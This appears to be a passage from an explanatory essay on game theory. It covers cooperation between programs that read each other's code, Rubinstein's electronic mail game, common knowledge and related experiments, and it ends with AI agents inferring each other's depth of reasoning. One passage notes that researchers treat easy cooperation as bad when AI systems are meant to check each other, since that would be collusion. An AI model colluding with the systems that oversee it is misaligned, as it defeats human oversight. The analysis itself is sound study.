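Suppose the caution level is 0.8, so a program cooperates when at least 80% of the distribution it receives consists of programs it would cooperate with. If both players submit TitForTatBot, each program would cooperate with five of the candidates, which have a combined probability of about 84%, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If Bill switches to DupocBot, Rose's TitForTatBot receives a distribution centred on DupocBot. It would cooperate with about 93% of that distribution, so it cooperates. Bill's DupocBot receives the distribution in the table. The three candidates it would cooperate with have a combined probability of 79.9%, so it defects and Bill gets 3.

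DupocBot thus exploits TitForTatBot by mistake, because the transparency is slightly too low for it to recognise a cooperator. At a transparency of 0.48, DupocBot's total passes 80%, so it cooperates and Bill no longer gains by switching. This matches the threshold Duclaux and colleagues report for this caution level. The table below gives the lowest transparency at which they find a fully cooperative equilibrium for each caution level.

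| Caution level | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about behaviour | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Information about code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

More cautious programs always need clearer information to cooperate. At caution levels up to 0.7, information about code supports cooperation at a lower level of clarity than the other kind of information does, but at 0.8 and 0.9 it needs to be clearer. Duclaux and colleagues consider low thresholds bad because they have in mind AI systems that should be checking each other, where cooperation would be collusion.

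### What a reader must be able to tell apart

Their theorem on undetectable deviations explains what happens when misreading hides the part of a program that determines its action. Suppose Bill and Rose have submitted an equilibrium pair of programs, and Bill can always switch to a program that takes any action he likes but gives Rose's program the same input. Her action stays the same when he switches. He cannot gain by switching in equilibrium, so his original action must already be a best reply to hers. If Rose has the same freedom, both actions are best replies, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma that means both players defect.

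In a game with two actions, a player has this freedom only if every program shares its distribution with at least one other. A library of eight programs can then have at most four different distributions. But the eight programs in the experiment all behave differently, so the map based on behaviour gives each its own distribution whenever transparency is above zero. The theorem therefore does not explain why cooperation fails at low transparency in the experiment.

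The programs' own rule explains it. Under this map the true program always gets the highest probability, because every other candidate differs from it in some way. A program that assumed its opponent was the most likely candidate would be right every time, even at a transparency of 0.01. The programs in the experiment discard this information by comparing a total with a fixed caution level. Their thresholds therefore depend as much on that rule as on how much the programs can see. Noise that varied from game to game, as in Oesterheld and colleagues' example, might produce quite different thresholds.

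The model also leaves out doubt about what the other side has seen, because the set of programs and the transparency maps are common knowledge. Bill's program may be unable to tell which program it faces, but both sides know how clearly each can see the other's code.

### Doubt about the other side's reader

Real players would often not know how reliably the other side reads code. To see when this matters, return to the error rate x and suppose that each player chooses between a conditional cooperator and a program that always defects. If Bill thinks that Rose has submitted the conditional cooperator with probability r, he should do the same when

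r ≥ x / (2 − 4x).

He needs about 0.5% confidence in her when the error rate is 1%, and about 6% when it is 10%. The confidence he needs rises to 37.5% at an error rate of 30%, 50% at one third, and 100% at 40%.

Kajii and Morris's result on robust equilibria applies to this choice between two programs. When the error rate is below one third, the required confidence is under one half, so cooperation is risk-dominant and survives any doubts that are rarely justified. When the error rate is between one third and 40%, two conditional cooperators are still in equilibrium if everyone knows the error rate, but some patterns of small doubts can destroy that equilibrium.

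Suppose the error rate is 35%, so the required confidence is about 58%. In one game in a hundred, Bill's reader breaks and passes every program, so Rose does best to submit a defector. Only Rose learns whether the reader works. If it does, her computer sends a message to Bill's, and the two computers exchange automatic receipts, each lost with probability 1%, before the players submit anything.

If Bill has heard nothing, he thinks it slightly more likely than not that his reader is broken and that Rose will defect, so he submits a defector. If Rose has sent the news and received no receipt, she is only 49.75% sure that he got it, as in the electronic mail game. She would need to be 58% sure to submit the conditional cooperator, so she submits a defector too. By induction, both players submit defectors however many receipts they get. With an error rate of 10%, a player in Rose's position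 needs to be only 6% sure. She can then submit the conditional cooperator as long as Bill does so whenever he hears from her, and the induction stops.

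## Would rational agents follow the unravelling argument?

Every unravelling so far depends on what the players believe about each other's reasoning. Bill stays home at a count of 1 because he expects Rose to stay home at a count of 1, and he expects that because he assumes she has worked through the previous step and trusts him to have done the same. If either doubts that the other has reasoned this way, the argument may fail.

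### What the generals must believe about each other

Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, thinks this assumption is the mistake in the standard analysis. He imagines the generals explaining to their queen that they let the enemy go because seventeen messages were not quite enough. He finds this behaviour bizarre and asks which premise implies it.

His answer starts with a theorem about two conditions, rationality and transparency to oneself. A general is rational, in the theorem's sense, if he attacks only when he believes the other will attack. He is transparent to himself if, whenever he attacks, he believes that he is attacking. Common belief is defined like common knowledge, with "believes" in place of "knows". If both generals meet both conditions and commonly believe that they do, then whenever they both attack, they commonly believe that they are both attacking.

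To see why, suppose both generals attack. Each believes that the other is attacking, because he is rational, and that he himself is attacking, because he is transparent to himself. Each also believes that the other meets the conditions, so he can conclude by the same reasoning that the other believes both are attacking. Each further level of belief in the attack requires one further level of belief in the conditions. Messages that can get lost never produce common belief in the attack, so these generals never attack.

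Lederman then weakens one premise. The generals are still rational, but they have only mutual belief of order n that they are. He proves that the conclusion no longer follows, no matter how large n is. His proof describes a chain of possible situations. In the first, the northern general attacks even though he thinks that the southern general may stay in camp. In the second, both generals are rational, but the southern general cannot rule out the first situation. Each further situation adds a level of mutual belief in rationality, and both generals still attack without common belief that they will.

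He illustrates the model with two generals who have never met. Each thinks that the other may be a fanatic who attacks no matter what, and that the other may think the same of him. They exchange notes that read "I will attack only if I believe that you will". When each has sent and received one, they have mutual belief of order 2 that they are rational, but not of order 3. They can then sensibly attack, which they could not do if they had common belief in their rationality, so a reputation for recklessness helps them even if it is undeserved.

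### How much doubt stops the induction?

Lederman extends the argument to the electronic mail game by adding an irrational type of player, who takes the risky action even when it is against their interest. In his example, one type of opponent thinks there is a 60% chance that she faces this irrational player. Much less doubt about the other player's rationality is enough for Bill and Rose when M = 2, L = 3 and one message in a hundred is lost.

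Call a player reckless if they go to the cinema whenever they know that the good film is there. Suppose Bill's count is 1 and he thinks that Rose is reckless with probability r. If she is sensible, she goes only from a count of 2. He thinks it 49.75% likely that her count is 2, in which case she goes either way, and 50.25% likely that her count is 1, in which case she goes only if she is reckless. He needs to be 60% sure of meeting her, so he goes if

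0.4975 + 0.5025 × r ≥ 0.6,

which means that r must be at least 20.4%. A sensible Rose with a count of 2 is then certain that Bill has her message and will go, so she goes too. If she is in fact sensible, they meet on 98% of the nights when the film is at the cinema.

If r is below 20.4%, Bill stays home. If Rose has equally little doubt about him, she stays home with a count of 2 by the same calculation, and so on for every higher count. The standard result therefore holds even if the players aren't certain of each other's rationality. It is enough that each is at least 80% sure, whatever their count, that the other is sensible, and that they commonly believe this of each other.

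This limits the reply to cases where there is a substantial doubt about rationality at some level of the players' beliefs about each other, though any finite depth of belief in rationality can be compatible with coordination. For example, Bill may be sure that Rose is sensible, but think that she thinks that he suspects her of being reckless. He then expects her to go once her count reaches 2, and he does the same. A doubt at a higher level delays the meeting by more messages but doesn't prevent it.

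### The defence of the standard result

A defender of the argument can assume that the generals also have common belief in rationality, and it then follows again that they won't attack. Lederman accepts this but denies that it is a paradox, because attacking after seventeen messages seemed obviously sensible, but nobody had an intuition about generals who commonly believe each other to be rational. He concludes that if people do attack, and sensibly, they lack this common belief.

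The defender can accept that too, because on this view the theorem only describes what agents do if they commonly believe that they are rational. Experiments on agents who lack that belief cannot refute it. The remaining disagreement is about how many agents satisfy the condition. Lederman compares assuming common belief in rationality to treating a moving object as a point in physics, a simplification that often gives the right answer but does not show that real objects have no length.

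He also denies that ideal rationality would give agents the missing belief. Standard decision theory requires a rational agent to be certain of the laws of logic, but not of the laws of physics, and the rationality of another agent is more like a law of physics. This seems right for strangers, but it is less convincing for two agents who each have good evidence about how the other was built, particularly since 80% confidence was enough to keep Bill and Rose at home.

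### Players who stop reasoning

Rubinstein suspected that his result seems paradoxical because people do not reason by mathematical induction. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) builds a theory on this suspicion. In it, each player has a depth of reasoning, which limits how many times they can ask what the other will do and respond to the answer. A player of depth 0 follows some simple rule, a player of depth 1 responds as well as possible to a player of depth 0, and deeper players respond to players shallower than themselves.

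Suppose for now that a player of depth 0 goes to the cinema as soon as they know the film is there, and that each player thinks the other is exactly one step shallower. A Rose of depth 1 expects Bill to go if her message reached him. With a count of 1, she is slightly less than 50% sure it did, so she waits for a count of 2. A Bill of depth 2 expects her to do this, so he also waits for a count of 2. The table shows the next steps of the calculation.

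| Depth of both players | Rose goes from a count of | Bill goes from a count of | Chance that both go when the film is at the cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 97% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 96% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 100 | 51 | 51 | 36% |
| No limit | never | never | 0% |

The unravelling stops if one player's reasoning is limited and the other knows it. Suppose Bill has depth 2 and Rose can reason without limit. She knows that he goes to the cinema whenever his count is at least 2, so she goes whenever hers is at least 3, because she is then certain that his has reached 2. They meet on 96% of film nights. If she wrongly believes that he reasons as far as she does, she stays home, and he goes alone and loses 3 on almost all film nights.

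Strzalecki points out that limited depth alone does not restore coordination. If each player thinks the other reasons exactly one step less deeply, the number of messages a player needs before attacking rises with depth, so no number is enough for every player. If deep players instead think it likely enough that the other is much shallower, there is a single number of messages at which players of every depth attack. He proves that this still holds when some players have unlimited depth. In his game, where the payoff is 1 for victory and −2 for a failed attack, it is enough that these players make up less than a third of the population and know their true share.

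All of this depends on what a player of depth 0 does. If that player stays home, so does a player of depth 1 and everyone deeper. If a player of depth 0 tosses a coin, Bill has a 50% chance of company but needs 60%, so he stays home too. The result still holds if the rule is more cautious than the one in the table, such as waiting for ten messages before going. Strzalecki does not consider the equilibrium in which everyone stays home a problem, since staying home is also an equilibrium when the film's location is common knowledge. He set out to explain how the better equilibrium could survive. It does under these assumptions, but the theory does not predict that players will reach it.

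### Players who lose count

The unravelling argument can fail even when a player reasons perfectly, because the player may lose count of the messages. Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, gives the example of a screen that cannot display the number 18. It shows 17 for both 17 and 18 messages, then jumps to 19.

Suppose this is Bill's screen and Rose plans to go from a count of 18. When Bill sees 17, his true count is 17 or 18, and in each case Rose's count is either the same or one higher. These four possibilities are about equally likely, and Rose stays home only in the one where her count is 17. Bill is therefore about 75% sure that she will go, and his expected payoff from going is about 0.73, so he goes. Rose, whose screen works, knows that Bill goes whenever his screen shows 17 or more, so she goes when her count is 18. Below those counts, the usual induction applies and both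 stay home. They now meet on about 71% of film nights.

The fault also changes the behaviour of players whose counts are far from it. With counts of 60, both screens are accurate and both players know exactly what they would have known with perfect screens, but they now go to the cinema instead of staying home.

Dulleck proves a general version. Coordination depends on the share of the situations a player cannot tell apart in which the other player would still hold back. With perfect counting, this share is just above one half. If some block of counts brings it low enough for the payoffs, the players can coordinate from that block onwards. They can also coordinate if they count in units, such as every third message, unless both use units of the same odd size and the units overlap in exactly the way that preserves the one-half share. However, Dulleck assumes that the probability of losing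 track is common knowledge, or at least commonly believed, so his reply still relies on a shared belief, though a different one.

### Choosing how much attention to pay

Binmore and Samuelson let players choose how attentive to be. As Dulleck describes their model, sending and observing messages both lower a player's payoff, and the loss grows with the highest number of messages the player can recognise. In their evolutionary version, coordinating on the better action after enough messages is stable, meaning that players who do something else cannot spread through the population.

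Rose gains little from looking at receipts. If Bill goes whenever he gets her message, staying home when no receipt comes raises her average payoff by only about 0.01 per film night, as calculated earlier. If the effort of checking outweighs that gain, she does better not to look, and Bill need not worry that a missing receipt will keep her home.

This reply becomes stronger as the network improves. If the network loses one message in a million, checking is worth only about a millionth of a unit, so even a very small effort is enough to deter her. In Rubinstein's game, a better network never helps, because checking takes no effort. The reply's weakness is that it only works if checking takes some effort. A computer that logs receipts automatically may come close to Rubinstein's assumption, unless it was designed to ignore the log when deciding.

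### Doing without common knowledge altogether

Lederman (2017) argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that people never have common knowledge, or even any approximation of it. In his example, two perfect reasoners, Roman and Columba, appear on a game show and can see each other's faces. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with a randomly chosen boat. If both press a button and the new mast is taller, each wins $1,000. If only one presses, or the new mast is not taller, anyone who pressed pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall.

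Everyone can see that it is taller, but people's visual impressions vary slightly. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows, it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. If it does, then for all she knows, it looks 298 cm tall to him. After 200 steps, the chain reaches 100 cm. So Roman and Columba do not have common knowledge that the mast is taller than the toy's, even though both can see that it is. Unlike the earlier argument about slow and drifting clocks, this one does not depend on when anyone learns the fact.

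One could conclude that coordination requires only ordinary probabilities, not common knowledge. The game show supports this, because pressing is worthwhile if the other contestant is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%, likely to press. Even a contestant whose mast looks barely taller than 100 cm thinks there is about a 50% chance that the other has seen a taller one, so one contestant's caution never has to make the next one cautious.

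If the penalty were $1,500, the required confidence would be 60%, and small differences in perception could prevent coordination just as lost receipts do. If the masts came in many finely graded sizes, a contestant who saw 101 cm would hold back for fear that the other saw less than 100, which would make one who saw 102 cm hold back, and so on up to 300. Probabilistic belief removes the need for certainty, but it doesn't guarantee coordination. The electronic mail game is already stated in probabilities, and Bill and Rose still fail to meet in it.

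Under updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the plan it would have chosen before receiving its evidence. This alone helps no more than giving written plans to assistants helped the filmgoers, because each step of the induction also improves the plan of the player who takes that step. The table shows average payoffs on film nights.

| Plan | Rose | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Both go from a count of 1 | 1.95 | 1.98 |
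| Rose waits for 2, Bill goes from 1 | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| Both wait for 2 | 1.91 | 1.94 |
| Rose waits for 3, Bill for 2 | 1.92 | 1.89 |

Each time a player becomes more cautious, they gain about 0.01 and the other loses about 0.05, so after each has done it once, both are worse off than at the start. If they chose a plan together, they would have good reason to stop at one of the first two rows. But when each chooses alone, one of them can gain by becoming more cautious than either row prescribes.

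Rose might have a different reason not to wait for a second count if she treats her own choice as evidence about Bill's. Waiting gains her 0.01, but she loses 0.049 if Bill then waits too. She should therefore not wait if her choice makes it at least 21 percentage points more likely that Bill chooses the same. Two copies of the same program have much better reason to believe in such a link than strangers, who have little.

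The doubts that Lederman and Strzalecki rely on raise a similar problem. They stop the unravelling only while Bill and Rose are each unsure how the other thinks, and people who deal with each other repeatedly tend to find out.

### What people do

In experiments on the electronic mail game, participants coordinated as Rubinstein expected people to, but did so less with practice. Colin Camerer reports the experiments in *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003), and Strzalecki summarises the results. Participants played a version of the game several times, each time with a new random partner and a cap on the number of messages. In every repetition, more messages led more participants to attack. In the early repetitions, very few refused to attack, and nobody refused after six or more messages.

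With repetition, participants demanded more and more messages before they would attack, until they demanded more than the cap allowed and coordination stopped. Strzalecki suggests that they may have learned that others reasoned further than they had thought, or may have begun to reason further themselves. Either way, experience moved them towards the standard prediction. The cap complicates the comparison with Rubinstein's game, because it creates equilibria with coordination that his game lacks. If anything, this makes the decline more striking, since perfectly rational players could have kept coordinating.

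*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports an experiment modelled on a speculative attack against a currency, in which attacking is profitable only if enough others join. In some sessions everyone had the same information about the payoffs, and in others each participant had private information. In theory, the game can have several equilibria when the payoffs are common knowledge, but only one when participants have slightly different private information.

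The researchers found only small differences between the two conditions, and behaviour was about equally predictable in both. With common information, participants attacked according to a threshold somewhat closer to the one that would have been best for everyone, while with private information the threshold was nearer to the theory's single equilibrium. Participants thus responded to the loss of common knowledge in the expected direction.

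Researchers interpret these results differently. Lederman cites the experiment among those in which people sensibly coordinate without common knowledge, while *Sunspots in Global Games* cites it as evidence that behaviour is close to the theory's predictions. Kneeland (2016) shows that models of limited depth of reasoning predict the thresholds, how they change with the payoffs, and the differences between public and private information. She argues that equilibrium theory is wrong about the coordinating role of each kind of information. Her analysis explains existing results, so it is not an independent test of the models.

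*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), by Kyle Thomas and colleagues, varied the depth of shared knowledge directly. Participants had to decide whether to take a risk that would pay off only if their partner took it too. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, the partners were a baker and a butcher who could profit by making buns and hot dogs on the same day. There were four conditions:

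- The baker learned the day's price privately, with no sign that the butcher knew it.
- In two conditions, a messenger gave them some shared knowledge. In one of these, the butcher knew that the baker knew the price, but did not know that the baker knew that he knew.
- A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

About 10% of participants with private knowledge tried to coordinate, compared with just under half of those with either kind of shared knowledge. The share was highest after the loudspeaker announcement. A few levels of knowledge therefore helped a great deal, though less than a public announcement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that anything short of common knowledge is worthless. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that people are highly sensitive to whether knowledge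 is common, and connects this with everyday coordination such as keeping to opposite sides of a staircase.

Lederman objects that such experiments do not isolate common knowledge in the technical sense. A loudspeaker makes a price public, and people may respond to that publicity without representing a hierarchy of beliefs about one another's beliefs. Common knowledge would then be one way to model the loudspeaker's effect, but might not cause it.

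It is also unclear why people stop partway through the reasoning. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, note that researchers usually blame a limited ability to think through "I think that you think that I think". They propose a way to test this without separately measuring participants' cognitive ability. The answer matters for predicting how more capable agents would behave. Better reasoners would coordinate less if people coordinate because they cannot follow the induction. But if people can follow it and doubt that others will, ability alone would make no difference, and behaviour would depend on the evidence agents have about each other.

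### Reading how far the other side reasons

Source code can provide that evidence. Consider again the agents who choose after seeing their receipts, with S = −3 and an auditor to deter cheating. They defected at every count because each assumed that the other would follow the induction to the end. Suppose instead that Bill's agent contains a limit on its reasoning that anyone can read. Once it has read the other agent's code, it cooperates without considering whether its own code arrived. When Rose's agent has read this, it is certain that Bill's agent has read its code and will cooperate, so it cooperates too, however far it reasons. Bill averages 1.93 instead of 0.

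The agents do not have to guess each other's depth or share a theory of how people think. Rose's agent needs to be only 60% confident that it has understood the limit correctly. As before, this works only if Bill cannot overrule his agent after the receipts arrive.

Bill also has a reason to keep the limit low. If his agent waits for a count of 2, Rose's waits for 3, and his average falls to about 1.89. Each further step of reasoning lowers his average a little more, because the exchange has to last longer before either agent cooperates. A designer who knows that the other side will read the code therefore has a reason to build an agent that reasons less.

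Reading each other's reasoning can also prevent cooperation. The two unalterable programs described earlier weigh the odds from their own counts and defect every time. Lederman can plausibly deny that two human generals commonly believe each other to be rational, but these programs can read each other's reasoning, which gives them the common belief that the induction depends on. If they had been unable to do so, and each had thought it 21% likely that the other was reckless, they could have cooperated.

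How easily an agent can find the limit on another program's depth of reasoning depends on the kind of program it is reading. In a short program, the limit may be a single number in a loop. A language model has no such number in its code, and how deeply it reasons about another agent may change with the wording of the question, so a reader would have to estimate that depth from the model's behaviour.
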